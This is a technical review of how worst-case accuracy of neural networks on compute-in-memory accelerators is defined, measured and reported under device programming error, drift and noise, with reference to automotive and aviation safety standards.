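# Worst-case accuracy of neural networks under hardware error: why results are hard to compare and how to report them

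## How hardware error changes a network's weights

A compute-in-memory accelerator is a chip that multiplies inputs by weights inside the memory array that stores the weights. The weights are the numbers a neural network learns in training, and running the trained network consists mostly of multiplying them by inputs and adding up the products. An ordinary processor has to fetch each weight from memory before using it, which takes a great deal of time and energy. Compute-in-memory chips avoid most of this fetching, which makes them attractive for cars, phones, sensors and other equipment with a small power budget.

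The drawback of such a chip is that its memory devices hold analogue values, which never exactly match the ones the designer intended. A network that works well on a conventional computer therefore runs on the chip with slightly different weights, and nobody knows its exact accuracy until someone measures that particular chip. This hardly matters for sorting holiday photographs, but in a vehicle or a medical device it is important to know how badly the network could perform. Published worst-case accuracies for similar networks range from near-normal to zero.

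### Why the conductance is the weight

The core of the chip is a crossbar array, a grid of horizontal and vertical wires with a memory device at each crossing. The arithmetic is simple, and Yan, Hu and Shi (2022), in *On the Reliability of Computing-in-Memory Accelerators for Deep Neural Networks*, set it out in a few lines. Each device in a column has a conductance g, the inverse of its resistance. The chip applies the inputs as voltages V on the rows. By Ohm's law, device i passes a current Vᵢgᵢ into its column wire, and by Kirchhoff's current law the wire carries the sum:

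I = V₁g₁ + V₂g₂ + … + Vₙgₙ

The current from each column is the dot product of the input vector with the column's conductances. Every column receives the same voltages at once, so the array multiplies the vector by a whole matrix in one step. Converters at the edges turn digital inputs into voltages and turn the output currents back into digital numbers. Ordinary digital circuits handle the rest of the network, such as the non-linear functions between layers.

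The calculation uses each device's conductance as the weight, up to a fixed linear scaling, so any error in the conductance is an error in the weight. Take a column with two devices of 10 and 30 microsiemens (µS, the unit of conductance) and inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 volts. The column should carry 2 + 3 = 5 microamperes. If the second device holds 32 µS instead of 30, the column carries 5.2 microamperes, and the next layer receives a number that is 4 per cent too high. A digital memory cell with a slightly wrong voltage still reads as exactly 0 or 1, but this calculation has no rounding step to remove the error.

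Conductance cannot be negative, so designers usually store a signed weight on a pair of devices and subtract one current from the other. A single device tends to hold only one to four bits, so many designs split each weight across several devices and multiply their outputs by powers of two. For example, an 8-bit weight needs four 2-bit devices, with outputs multiplied by 1, 4, 16 and 64. The same conductance error therefore changes the weight 64 times as much in the device multiplied by 64 as in the device multiplied by 1.

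### Where the errors come from

Much of the work on these chips uses resistive random-access memory (RRAM), in which a thin insulating layer separates two electrodes. A voltage pulse in one direction, called a set pulse, builds a conducting filament of defects through the insulator and raises the conductance. A reset pulse in the other direction breaks the filament down. The filament grows slightly differently each time.

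Device variation is the difference between the value a memory device should hold and the value it does hold, and it has several causes. Fabrication is not uniform, so the same pulse leaves two devices at different conductances (device-to-device variation). When the pulse is repeated on a single device, the result also varies from trial to trial (cycle-to-cycle variation). Both produce programming error, which is set once programming ends, so the chip then classifies every image with the same wrong weights. A device instance is one real or simulated chip, with one fixed set of errors on all its weights.

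Read noise, by contrast, changes with every read. It arises because heat agitates the charge carriers, current arrives in discrete electrons, and the device occasionally traps a carrier for a while, which shifts its resistance. The amplifiers and converters at the end of each column add their own noise. Conductance also drifts after programming. In *Edge AI without Compromise*, Wan, Kubendran and colleagues (2021) built and tested NeuRRAM, a chip with three million RRAM devices. They found that most of the drift happens within a second of the last programming pulse and that it is much slower after that.

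The circuit around the devices also adds error, for example through voltage drops along the wires. Wan and colleagues compared measured accuracy with a simulation that included only drift and the limited resolution of the converters, the two defects that earlier studies most often modelled. For image classification on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, the simulated accuracy was 2.32 percentage points higher than the measured accuracy.

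Small errors in individual weights matter because later layers amplify the deviations from earlier ones and add their own. In the simulations of *CorrectNet* (2022), which multiply each weight by a random factor, accuracy fell noticeably even at low levels of variation. Yan and colleagues drew 10,000 sets of Gaussian weight errors for LeNet, a small network that classifies handwritten digits, and found that for a single input, the change in each output also closely followed a Gaussian distribution. They acknowledge that their evidence for this is empirical and not a proof.

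Worst-case studies omit most of this list. The fullest of them, *Compute-in-Memory based Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems* (Yan, Hu and Shi, 2023), models programming error and treats it as independent from device to device, although it notes that fabrication defects correlate across a chip. In an average, the independence assumption determines how often errors reinforce each other, but in a worst case it allows every combination of individually permitted errors, including combinations that a real production line might never produce.

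### Write-verify, and the bound it provides

The quickest way to program a device is to work out the pulses in advance and apply them without checking the device's state. *Realizing In-Memory Baseband Processing for Ultra-Fast and Energy-Efficient 6G* (2023), a study of radio hardware, contrasts this with write-verify, which reads the device after every pulse and is the standard remedy for programming error.

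On NeuRRAM, the controller reads the device's conductance and, if it is below the target, applies a weak set pulse of 1.2 volts for one microsecond. It then reads again and raises the voltage by 0.1 volts for each further attempt. If the conductance overshoots, the controller switches to reset pulses, starting at 1.5 volts, and lowers the conductance in the same way. The loop stops when the reading is within 1 µS of the target (the maximum conductance is 40 µS for image networks) or after 30 reversals of direction. Devices needed 8.52 pulses on average, and 99 per cent came within 1 µS of the target before reaching the reversal limit.

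Verification takes time in proportion to the number of weights. *A compute-in-memory chip based on resistive random-access memory*, the journal version of the NeuRRAM work, estimates 56 microseconds per device if the control electronics were on the same chip. The image network in that work, a ResNet-20, occupies 553,524 devices, so one pass over them in sequence would take about half a minute. *SWIM* (2022) cites a much longer time from earlier work on other hardware, more than a week for ResNet-18, a larger network with some 11 million weights. At NeuRRAM's estimated rate, and with two devices per weight, ResNet-18 would take about twenty minutes. Verification time evidently depends a great deal on the equipment, so no single figure should be used for all hardware.

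Write-verify limits the error in each weight, because the loop accepts a device only once its error is below a threshold. A worst-case study can then look for the most harmful combination of errors within those limits. Without write-verify, programming error is usually modeled as Gaussian, which makes large errors improbable but sets no limit on their size. The network could in principle end up with any weights that the devices can hold, including some that classify nothing correctly. Worst-case accuracy would then be zero for any network, which is no help to a designer.

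In practice, write-verify does not strictly enforce this limit. One device in a hundred on NeuRRAM never reached the acceptance range, which would mean about 5,500 devices for the ResNet-20. The verifying read is also noisy, so the threshold applies to the measured value, not the true one. Choi, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *HARP*, simulated write-verify under severe read noise and found that wrong readings led to wrong corrections, which reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy by more than 20 per cent. They propose reading a whole column in combined patterns, which reduces the loss to about 1 per cent.

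Drift is the bigger difficulty. Wan and colleagues found that conductance drifted after programming with a standard deviation of about 2.8 µS, well beyond the 1 µS tolerance that the write-verify loop had enforced. Repeating the whole procedure three times reduced this to about 2 µS. If the remaining errors are Gaussian and centred on the target, about six in ten devices end up outside that tolerance. A bound from write-verify therefore holds at the moment of programming. Whether it still holds an hour later depends on the memory technology, so a study that relies on the bound needs evidence that it does.

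Researchers do not agree on how to model a verified device. Yan and colleagues used hard limits in 2023, but in their 2022 chapter they modeled the error left after write-verify as a Gaussian, with a standard deviation derived from the threshold. Qin, Yan and colleagues also use a Gaussian in *Sustainable Deployment of Deep Neural Networks on Non-Volatile Compute-in-Memory Accelerators* (2025), and they list write-verify as one way to keep its spread acceptable. The method in *SWIM* verifies only the small share of weights to which the network's accuracy is most sensitive, and it keeps accuracy close to that of an ideal chip. This is sensible when average performance is the goal, but it leaves the error in most weights unbounded, which makes a worst-case claim harder to support.

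### Two ways of training for error

The other defence is to train a network that tolerates the errors. Noise-injection training, which some papers call variation-aware training, adds a new set of random errors to the weights at each training step. The program computes how the weights should change to reduce the network's mistakes, then removes the errors and updates the clean weights. On Wan and colleagues' chip, the noise was about 10 per cent of the largest weight in a layer, but they found that training with more noise than this worked best (20 per cent for CIFAR-10). They also found that noise made the network rely more evenly on its weights, instead of depending on a few large ones, which probably explains the benefit. The method is slow, and Yan and colleagues cite at least ten times as many training iterations on handwritten digits.

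Adversarial weight training replaces the random errors with deliberately harmful ones. It adapts a method that trains networks on images altered to fool them. At each training step, a gradient-based search looks for the error within the permitted bound that does the most damage to the current network. The program adds that error to the weights, computes the update from the damaged network and applies it to the undamaged one. Searching at every step takes a lot of computation, so Yan and colleagues (2023) devised an approximation that needs less, which they combine with noise injection. Random noise prepares a network for the errors typical of manufactured chips, whereas adversarial training concentrates on rare combinations of errors that may never occur in one, so a ranking of the two methods depends heavily on the test.

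### From the average chip to the worst one

Qin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Small Variations Become Big Failures* that most studies in their field report average accuracy. The practical reason is that averages are easy to estimate. Monte Carlo sampling draws many random device instances and measures the accuracy of each, and the mean converges quickly. Qin and colleagues (2025) used 200 draws and obtained a 95 per cent confidence interval of ±0.01. The mean is also a reasonable measure for a product in which an occasional poor unit is only a nuisance.

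Sampling device errors at random gives little information about the extremes. Suppose that all inputs to one column of a crossbar equal one, and that each of its 256 devices carries an independent error of typical size e. The errors mostly cancel, so their sum is typically about 16e. If every error had size e and the same sign, the sum would be 256e. A bound on each device's error permits this case, but random draws almost never come near it.

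Worst-case accuracy matters in safety-critical uses because a car or an infusion pump contains one device instance, and a good average over the production run does not help the person whose chip is bad. Yan and colleagues argue that designers of aircraft flight control, nuclear systems and medical devices should consider the worst case, however improbable it is. They also suggest that manufacturers test every programmed chip instead of a random sample. This would catch bad chips but miss later drift, and it would come too late to guide the design. Qin and colleagues, a group that includes the same three researchers, concede in 2026 that the very worst combinations of errors may be exceedingly rare and hard to use as an engineering target. They prefer a measure of the worst few per cent of chips.

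In the 2023 study, different methods gave very different worst-case accuracies for the same network. Without hardware error, a ResNet-18 classified 95.14 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its lowest accuracy in 100,000 random draws was 88.77 per cent. An existing gradient-based attack on the weights lowered accuracy to 10.00 per cent, which is no better than guessing, and the study's own search lowered it to 0.00 per cent.

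Every worst-case accuracy figure depends on four choices. The first is the quantity reported, which may be the lowest accuracy that any permitted error can cause or the accuracy that all but the worst 1 per cent of chips exceed. The second is the error set, the weight errors that the evaluation allows, including its bound and its assumptions about independence and drift. The third is the method, because random draws and a directed search explore the same errors very differently, and neither can prove that no worse error exists. The fourth is the budget, the number of chips drawn or search steps taken, because the lowest accuracy found can fall but never rise as the budget grows.

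## What "worst-case accuracy" can mean

Researchers use "worst-case accuracy" for at least four different numbers. These can differ by more than 80 percentage points for a single network, so anyone comparing two studies first has to find out which number each reports.

### Four definitions

Let W be the trained weights and e the errors on one chip, with one entry per weight. A(e) is the share of a fixed set of test images that the network classifies correctly when its weights are W + e. All four numbers summarise A(e) over many possible values of e.

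Absolute worst-case accuracy is the minimum of A(e) over every e in the error set. Yan, Hu and Shi (2022), in *Computing-In-Memory Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems*, defined it for chips with write-verify. Their error set contains every e in which no weight is off by more than a fixed bound, and they look for the e that makes the network classify the fewest images correctly. The same e applies to the whole test set, because a chip classifies every image with the same wrong weights.

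This last condition is easy to overlook. Suppose there are ten test images and ten permitted errors, each of which makes the network misclassify a different image. A chip has only one of these errors, so it still classifies nine images correctly, and the absolute worst-case accuracy is 90 per cent. An evaluator who chose the most harmful error separately for each image would report zero. That calculation might suit read noise, which changes with every read, but it is too harsh for programming error.

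The k-th percentile accuracy needs a probability distribution over e as well as a set. It is the accuracy q for which

P(A(e) ≤ q) = k/100

Yan, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Realistic Worst-Case Performance of NVCiM DNN Accelerators*, proposed the k-th percentile of accuracy as a measure for safety-critical uses. To estimate it, they draw N device instances, sort the accuracies from low to high and take entry number N × k/100. With k = 1 and N = 10,000, this is the hundredth-lowest accuracy. The result depends on the assumed distribution of errors. For two kinds of ferroelectric transistor memory, for example, they assumed errors two or four times larger at the middle conductance levels than at the lowest and highest.

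The lowest accuracy in N samples is the smallest A(e) among N random draws. It depends on the experiment as much as on the network, since it varies between repetitions and tends to fall as N grows.

A certified lower bound is a number L together with a proof that A(e) ≥ L for every e in the error set. Zero is always a valid bound, so a low L may mean that the network is fragile or only that the bound is loose.

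An optimisation search only approximates these numbers. It returns the accuracy under the most harmful error it found, which may be well above the true minimum. For example, Yan and colleagues published a worst-case accuracy of 4.27 per cent for ConvNet, a small image network, and later found 1.51 per cent with a faster search.

The table below orders these quantities for an invented network that classifies 95 per cent of images correctly without hardware error.

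| Quantity | Invented accuracy (%) | What it depends on, besides the network and test set |
|---|---|---|
| Median chip | 93 | Error distribution |
| Lowest of 20 random chips | 90 | Error distribution, number of draws, luck |
| 1st percentile | 88 | Error distribution |
| Lowest of 100,000 random chips | 82 | Error distribution, number of draws, luck |
| Lowest found by a search | 9 | Error set, search method and effort |
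| Absolute worst case | 4 | Error set |
| Certified lower bound | 1 | Error set, strength of the proof |

Only part of this order is guaranteed. If every row refers to the same error set, the certified bound cannot exceed the absolute worst case, and the absolute worst case cannot exceed any of the other accuracies. The order of the others can vary. For example, the lowest accuracy among 20 random chips is above the 1st percentile about 82% of the time, so a small sample usually makes a network look better than its 1st percentile does.

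The worst-case accuracy in one study can be higher than the 1st percentile in another if the studies allow different errors. For LeNet, a small digit classifier, the 2022 search found a lowest accuracy of 7.35 per cent with each weight error limited to 0.03. Yan and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained LeNet with Gaussian errors, which have no such limit, and report a 1st percentile of 6.05 per cent under the strongest errors they tested. One in a hundred of their simulated chips therefore does worse than the "absolute worst case" of the earlier work. Both figures can be correct, but a reader who saw only the names of the two measures would expect the worst case to be lower.

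### The dispute over which number matters

The researchers who defined the problem have argued for both the absolute minimum and the percentile.

In 2022 Yan and colleagues argued that where a failure can be fatal, designers must consider the worst case "regardless of its likelihood". Write-verify does not limit how errors combine, so every combination within the bound counts as possible. They concluded that designers should be cautious about using these chips in safety-critical systems.

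Most of this is reasonable, but the paper gives little support for the conclusion that likelihood does not matter when failure kills people. It cites two references, one on learning reference classes and one on certifying neural networks, and neither is a safety standard.

The percentile paper, from July 2023, begins with the same concern, that even an extremely unlikely prediction failure is unacceptable in safety-critical applications. Yan and colleagues then put the probability of the worst case below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and say designers can safely ignore it "in common natural environments". They think designers need a number that leaves out extreme corner cases but still describes bad chips, and they propose the 1st percentile. Three of the five authors, Yan, Hu and Shi, had also written the 2022 paper.

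These premises do not fit together well. A measure that disregards one chip in a hundred does not help designers who cannot accept even extremely improbable failures. If designers can ignore some failures, they need to know how improbable a failure has to be, and the paper gives no reason for drawing the line at 1 per cent. Showing that the absolute worst case is negligible does not justify ignoring the worst hundredth of chips. An event with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ will never happen, while one with a probability of 10⁻² will happen to about a thousand cars in a fleet of 100,000, and every failure rate that a safety engineer would seriously debate lies between those two probabilities.

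A better argument for the percentile is that it distinguishes between networks. Every ordinarily trained network in the 2022 paper had a worst-case accuracy below 8 per cent, which gives a designer little basis for choosing among them. At one moderate error level in the percentile paper, LeNet's 1st percentile accuracy was 38.15 per cent after ordinary training and 87.60 per cent after noise-injection training. The absolute worst case can sometimes distinguish between networks too. In the 2022 paper, adversarial weight training raised the lowest accuracy that the search could find for LeNet to 98.26 per cent.

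If the absolute minimum for an error set were proven to be 98 per cent, a designer would know that the network is at least 98 per cent accurate on every chip with errors in that set, however those errors are distributed. But a designer who knows only that the minimum is zero still needs a probability to judge whether any real chip will come near it.

Later papers by the same researchers did not settle the question. In the journal paper of December 2023, Yan and colleagues again required designers to consider the worst case "irrespective of its probability". They adopted the training method from the percentile paper but did not reply to its objection. In 2025 Qin and colleagues, who included all five people who wrote the percentile paper, published a further training method and reported accuracy as an average, not as a percentile or a minimum.

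### A probability without a derivation

The argument against the absolute worst case relies on the figure of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Yan and colleagues attribute it to the 2022 conference paper, but that paper contains neither the figure nor a calculation that would lead to it, and it gives no probability for the harmful error combinations.

If errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that 333 chosen weights all err in the harmful direction is 2⁻³³³, which is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The claim is therefore plausible for one particular pattern of errors across a whole network, but every other pattern is just as improbable, including the one on a chip that works perfectly well.

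A designer instead needs the probability that A(e) falls below the lowest accuracy the application can tolerate. This is the sum of the probabilities of all the error patterns that do enough damage, and there may be a great many of them. None of these papers calculates it. ResNet-18 never fell below 88.77 per cent in 100,000 random draws, which suggests that a collapse is rare when errors are independent, but those draws cannot support a figure anywhere near 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

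### If the errors are not independent

Both papers treat errors as independent from device to device, although Yan and colleagues noted in 2022 that fabrication defects have "both local and global correlations". Any statement about how rare a combination of errors is depends on this assumption, but the absolute minimum accuracy does not.

A column of memory devices shows how much is at stake. If n devices each have an error of typical size s, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the typical size of their sum is

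s × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

For the earlier example of 256 devices, this gives 16s when errors are independent and about 82s, five times as much, when their correlation is only 0.1.

Correlation also weakens the common remedy of storing one weight on several devices to average out their variation. According to *Training Deep Convolutional Neural Networks with Resistive Cross-Point Devices* (2017), this reduces the variation by the square root of the number of devices, so 13 devices reduce it by a factor of 3.6. With a correlation of 0.1 between devices, the factor would be 2.4, and adding more devices could not raise it above 3.2.

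More correlation can also reduce harm. Where a pair of devices stores a signed weight, an error that shifts both equally cancels out. The most harmful pattern may also require neighbouring weights to err in opposite directions, which a shared cause would make less likely. Whether correlation increases or reduces harm overall depends on the chip's layout and on the network. Finding out would require measuring how errors correlate on real chips, which none of these papers does.

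A percentile over all chips also doesn't show whether the bad ones are concentrated in a few batches. Suppose a factory makes 100 batches of 1,000 chips, and 1 per cent of all chips are bad. The 1st percentile is the same whether each batch contains ten bad chips or one entire batch is bad. The difference matters if each car uses two chips, one as a backup for the other. Both chips are bad in one car in 10,000 if chips go bad independently, but in one car in 100 if a single batch holds all the bad chips and each car's pair comes from one batch.

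The probability is irrelevant if an attacker chooses the errors, because they are then not random. The phrase "in common natural environments" implicitly excludes this case. The bounded minimum is still an awkward model of an attack. An attacker who could rewrite individual memory devices would have no reason to stay within the tolerance that write-verify enforces, and one who could only disturb the chip from outside, for example with heat, would have little control over individual weights. Aviation safety assessments also treat attacks separately, according to Sofema Aviation Services (2023), a training company. Their term "event" covers outside occurrences such as lightning and bird-strike but not sabotage.

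### How rare is rare enough

The 1st percentile does not limit how badly the chips below it perform. Suppose two networks both have a 1st percentile accuracy of 88 per cent, but the worst hundredth of chips score between 86 and 88 per cent with one network and 10 per cent with the other. The two networks are equal by this measure. Yan and colleagues say that the 1st percentile "guarantees a lower bound" on performance, but the guarantee covers only 99 chips in 100.

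Safety standards offer a way to judge whether that is enough. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, grades safety functions up to level D, the most demanding. Texas Instruments (2020) lists the standard's limits for random hardware failures as 100 FIT at levels B and C and 10 FIT at level D, where one FIT is one failure per billion hours. *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)* (2018) explains that the new version of the standard defines the measure as the average probability of failure per hour over the operational lifetime.

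To compare this with a share of chips, one has to multiply by a lifetime. In Compliance Magazine's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* gives 9,500 hours as a typical useful life in a car. At level D the calculation is

10 × 10⁻⁹ × 9,500 = 0.000095

or about one vehicle in 10,500. At levels B and C it is about one in 1,050. The 1st percentile leaves out one chip in 100, roughly a hundred times the level D allowance. A percentile to match level D would be near k = 0.01, and only one chip in 10,000 random draws would be expected to fall below it.

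This comparison is rough. A chip below the 1st percentile may still be accurate enough for its task, so it has not necessarily failed. On the other hand, the allowance has to cover the whole safety function, including sensors and wiring, so only part of it is available for the accelerator.

It is also unclear whether a badly programmed chip counts as a random hardware failure. Rajaram (2020) explains that the standards exclude systematic failures from the calculation and rely on a rigorous development process to control them. Programming error arises at random, but it is present from the chip's first hour of use rather than appearing later. If an assessor treated it as systematic, no percentile would satisfy the standard, and the manufacturer would have to show that its process keeps bad chips out.

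Aviation sets a stricter limit of one occurrence per billion flying hours for each failure condition that could cause a fatal accident. The International Federation of Airworthiness traces this limit to an estimate that aircraft systems caused about four accidents per 10 million flying hours. Regulators aimed for less than one, assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 such failure conditions, and divided the target among them. European guidance, as Sofema Aviation Services (2024) summarises it, calls a failure condition "extremely improbable" if nobody expects it to occur in the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type.

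By this standard, both sides of the dispute are partly right. Aviation standards do not require designers to guard against every combination of failures, however unlikely, and a combination with a true probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would be far below the threshold. But the burden of proof is on whoever wants to ignore a combination. In *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told designers to assume further failures after a first one, unless they could show that the combination was extremely improbable. A probability figure given without a derivation would not meet that requirement.

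The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which replaced the 1988 guidance, refers to a no-single-failure requirement and covers failures with a common cause under a separate heading. A designer who has to assume that any single component may fail could take the accelerator's worst-case accuracy to be zero and add a backup from a different batch. The system would then have to detect when the accelerator goes wrong. This may be difficult, because the damaged LeNet in the 2022 paper had an average confidence of 0.90 on the images it misclassified and 0.47 on those it classified correctly. A monitor that flagged only low-confidence outputs would miss most of the errors.

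### Testing every chip

In 2022, Yan and colleagues suggested testing every programmed chip. Doing so avoids much of this dispute, because a manufacturer can reject a bad chip without knowing how likely such a chip was.

To test a chip, the manufacturer programs it, runs a labelled set of images through it and compares the accuracy with a threshold. A test on 10,000 images measures an accuracy near 95 per cent to within about half a point, which is precise enough to detect a collapse. If the chip fails, the manufacturer can program it again. Reprogramming changes the errors that vary between attempts but not the permanent differences between devices, so some chips will fail repeatedly and be scrapped.

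The percentile is much more useful alongside such a test. If a network's 1st percentile is 88 per cent and the manufacturer sets the threshold at 88, about one chip in 100 will fail at the first attempt, whereas without the test it would go to a customer. The manufacturer can use the percentile to predict the cost of production, and k = 1 is a sensible choice for that purpose.

Two chips that pass the test still make different mistakes, because each has its own imperfections, as *RACE-AIMC* (2026) points out. Both may score 93 per cent, yet one may fail mainly on a kind of image that is very important in use but rare in the test set. To catch this, a manufacturer would need separate thresholds for the most important kinds of image, and enough test images of each.

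A factory test also measures the chip at only one moment. *Memristor-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* (2025) simulates conductance drift for up to 48 hours after programming, and damage that leaves between 1 and 10 per cent of devices stuck at arbitrary values. A test straight after programming would miss both. How long to wait before testing depends on the memory. On the NeuRRAM chip, most drift happened within a second, so a test an hour later would include most of it. Detecting faults that develop in service requires repeated tests, which equipment could run at start-up on a small stored set of images.

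However, an engineer choosing between two networks or two write-verify tolerances has no chips to test yet, and must predict how accurate the bad chips will be.

### The 2026 overview

In March 2026 Qin and colleagues, including Yan, Hu and Shi, used both notions in a short overview. They start with the minimisation from 2022 and write that "rare but plausible" combinations of errors can dominate the risk. They then describe the extreme configurations as possibly "exceedingly rare" and adopt the k-th percentile, with k = 1, as a realistic stand-in for the worst case, calling it "stable and actionable".

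Both adjectives are fair. Estimates of the 1st percentile from 10,000 draws agree to within about one percentage point, and engineers can train a network to improve that percentile. The overview also drops the figure of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which had no visible basis, but it gives no other probability, and without one the two parts are hard to reconcile. A combination of errors can dominate the risk only if its probability multiplied by its harm is large, and an exceedingly rare combination contributes almost nothing.

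The two remedies in the overview do not directly address the absolute minimum either. One is selective write-verify, the method in *SWIM*. The other trains the network with right-censored noise (random errors capped at a threshold) to raise the percentile. The overview omits the method in the December 2023 journal paper, which combines this noise with adversarial training to raise the absolute minimum.

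Training for the percentile also raises worst-case accuracy, but not enough to prevent the collapse to zero. Yan and colleagues tested this on ConvNet in the journal paper. At the smallest error level, right-censored noise raised worst-case accuracy from 12.20 to 34.16 per cent, and adding adversarial training raised it to 56.05 per cent. At the largest error level, the three figures were 0.68, 2.85 and 10.74 per cent.

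## The perturbation bound: which errors are allowed

Studies of compute-in-memory chips usually describe the allowed errors with one number, the perturbation bound, which is the largest error allowed on any single weight.

A perturbation bound means little without a unit. Suppose a network's largest weight is 0.3 and the bound is 0.03. If the bound is in the same units as the weights, it allows an error of 10 per cent of the largest weight. If it is a fraction of the largest weight, it allows 3 per cent. If it is a fraction of the step between adjacent levels of a 2-bit memory device, whose four levels are evenly spaced from zero to the largest weight, it allows 1 per cent.

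### From device tolerance to weight error

Yan and colleagues derived their 2022 bound from the write-verify tolerance. A device that stores K bits has 2^K levels, numbered from 0 to 2^K − 1. Write-verify leaves an error of at most th on each device, measured in steps between levels. A weight of M bits needs M/K devices, and the circuit multiplies the output of device i by 2^(iK), counting from i = 0. It multiplies the device's error by the same factor. The weight error is largest when every device is off by th in the same direction:

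bound = th × (1 + 2^K + 2^(2K) + … + 2^(M−K)) = th × (2^M − 1)/(2^K − 1)

With 2-bit devices and th = 0.06, a 4-bit weight has two devices with multipliers 1 and 4, so the bound is 0.06 × 5 = 0.30. An 8-bit weight has multipliers 1, 4, 16 and 64, and the bound is 0.06 × 85 = 5.1. Both figures count steps of the weight's lowest bit. The second looks much worse, but an 8-bit weight has 255 such steps and a 4-bit weight only 15. Dividing by the full scale, 2^M − 1, removes the difference:

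bound as a share of full scale = th/(2^K − 1)

This gives 0.02 in both cases. The right-hand side is the device's tolerance divided by its range. A 2-bit device, for example, covers three steps, and 0.06/3 = 0.02. A device accurate to 2 per cent of its range therefore gives a weight bound of 2 per cent, however many bits it holds. On NeuRRAM, the chip described earlier, the tolerance was 1 µS in a range of 40 µS, or 0.025.

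Most of the bound comes from the device with the largest multiplier. In the 4-bit example, that device contributes 0.24 of the 0.30, so halving th on it alone would cut the bound by 40 per cent.

Signed weights can make the bound larger. If a chip stores a weight as the difference between two devices' conductances, one may be 1 µS too high while the other is 1 µS too low. The weight would then be off by 2 µS, which is 5 per cent of full scale on NeuRRAM. Yan and colleagues write only that negative weights map "in a similar manner", and their bound doesn't include an error from a second device.

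### The published figure of 0.03

Yan and colleagues use a weight bound of 0.03 for all six networks in the 2022 paper, but this value doesn't follow from the formula. They program each device until its error is "below 0.1", equate this with th = 0.06 and arrive at 0.03. The formula gives 0.02 for a threshold of 0.06 and 0.033 for a threshold of 0.1. The published bound is therefore either 0.033 rounded down or a figure from somewhere else.

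One plausible source is the group's work on selective write-verify, since the 2022 paper cites *SWIM* for the 0.06. *U-SWIM* (Yan, Hu and Shi, 2023) extends that method and also programs devices until the error is below 0.06. It reports that the remaining errors have a standard deviation of 0.03. This fits the devices well, because errors spread evenly between −0.06 and +0.06 would have a standard deviation of 0.06/√3, or about 0.035. But a standard deviation describes the typical error rather than the largest, and this one is measured in device steps, not as a fraction of a weight.

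The measurements behind these models don't obviously settle the matter. In both papers, Yan and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that write-verify can bring weights to within 3 per cent of their ideal values. For its device settings, their percentile paper cites *Two-step write-verify scheme and impact of the read noise* (2020), a test of 2-bit RRAM cells. The 2020 paper's abstract reports that the cells gather "in the targeted range" within ten loops of set and reset pulses per step, but it doesn't give the width of that range or the spread of the cells inside it.

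The table below shows how much the readings differ for a 4-bit weight on two 2-bit devices. The first two rows assume that errors spread evenly up to the limit.

| Error on each device, in steps | Largest weight error (share of full scale) | Standard deviation of weight error (share of full scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Never above 0.06 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Never above 0.10 | 0.033 | 0.016 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.03 | No limit | 0.008 |
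| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.10 | No limit | 0.027 |

If the hardware really keeps every weight within 0.02, the collapses published for 0.03 happened under errors up to 50 per cent larger than it permits. The finding probably still holds for the two CIFAR-10 networks, ConvNet and ResNet-18, which begin to fail at far smaller bounds, but this is less certain for LeNet. If 0.03 is instead a standard deviation, the errors have no bound, so there is no limited set for a worst-case search to explore. About 5 per cent of Gaussian errors lie more than two standard deviations from the target, and a few lie much further out. The 2026 overview by Qin and colleagues still confuses bounded and Gaussian errors, describing those in earlier studies as "bounded but independent Gaussian noise", although a Gaussian has no bound.

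### Comparing a bound with a standard deviation

Independent errors partly cancel, so their standard deviations combine as squares. If each device has a standard deviation of σ, the weight has

σ × √(1 + 2^(2K) + 2^(4K) + … + 2^(2(M−K)))

in steps of its lowest bit. For a 4-bit weight on two 2-bit devices, σ = 0.10 gives 0.10 × √17 = 0.41 steps, or 0.027 of full scale. At this error level, Yan and colleagues report a 1st percentile accuracy of 70.72 per cent for an ordinarily trained LeNet. Their 2022 search, within a bound of 0.03, found an accuracy of 7.35 per cent for the same type of network.

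Although 0.027 and 0.03 are close, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.027 puts more than a quarter of the weight errors outside ±0.03. LeNet has about 105,000 weights in *U-SWIM*, and the largest of that many errors would typically be around 0.12, four times the bound. The percentile study therefore allowed much larger individual errors, yet it reported an accuracy 63 points higher.

Other published figures roughly split this gap into two parts. Within the 0.03 bound, the lowest of 100,000 randomly drawn LeNets scored 97.34 per cent. The 1st percentile of those draws is the thousandth-lowest accuracy, so it cannot be below 97.34 either. Replacing the absolute worst case with the 1st percentile, while keeping the same bound, raises the result from 7.35 to at least 97.34, or by about 90 points. Changing the error set from bounded to Gaussian then lowers it to 70.72, or by about 27 points.

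How much of the rise each change accounts for depends on which is made first. If the switch to unbounded Gaussian errors comes first, the absolute worst case may fall to zero, 7 points below the published figure, and the change of quantity would then account for 71 points. In either order, the change of quantity explains the whole rise, and the Gaussian error set lowers the figure.

The harmful error does damage because of which weights it changes and in which direction, not because it is unusually large overall. No weight is off by more than 0.03, so the root-mean-square error across the network cannot exceed 0.03. It is lower than that for the worst error Yan and colleagues found for LeNet, which left many weights unchanged and pushed most of the others to the limit. A random Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.027 is about as large overall, or larger.

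This comparison assumes that both studies measure error on the same scale, which is doubtful. In *U-SWIM*, a 4-bit LeNet on 2-bit devices with σ = 0.10 and no write-verify had a mean accuracy of 97.96 per cent over 3,000 simulated chips, with a standard deviation of 0.31 points. The percentile paper reports a 1st percentile accuracy of 70.72 per cent for the same network type, number of bits and σ. These results cannot come from the same distribution. If 1 per cent of chips were at least 27 points below the mean, the standard deviation would be at least 2.7 points.

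The networks came from different training runs, which may explain part of the difference. The percentile paper also multiplies device errors by the network's largest weight, but the equations in *U-SWIM* contain no such factor. Neither paper gives the largest weight of its LeNet, so a reader cannot convert one result into the other. The label "σ = 0.10" is not enough to reproduce an error set, even when the papers using it come from largely the same researchers.

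### How accuracy falls as the bound grows

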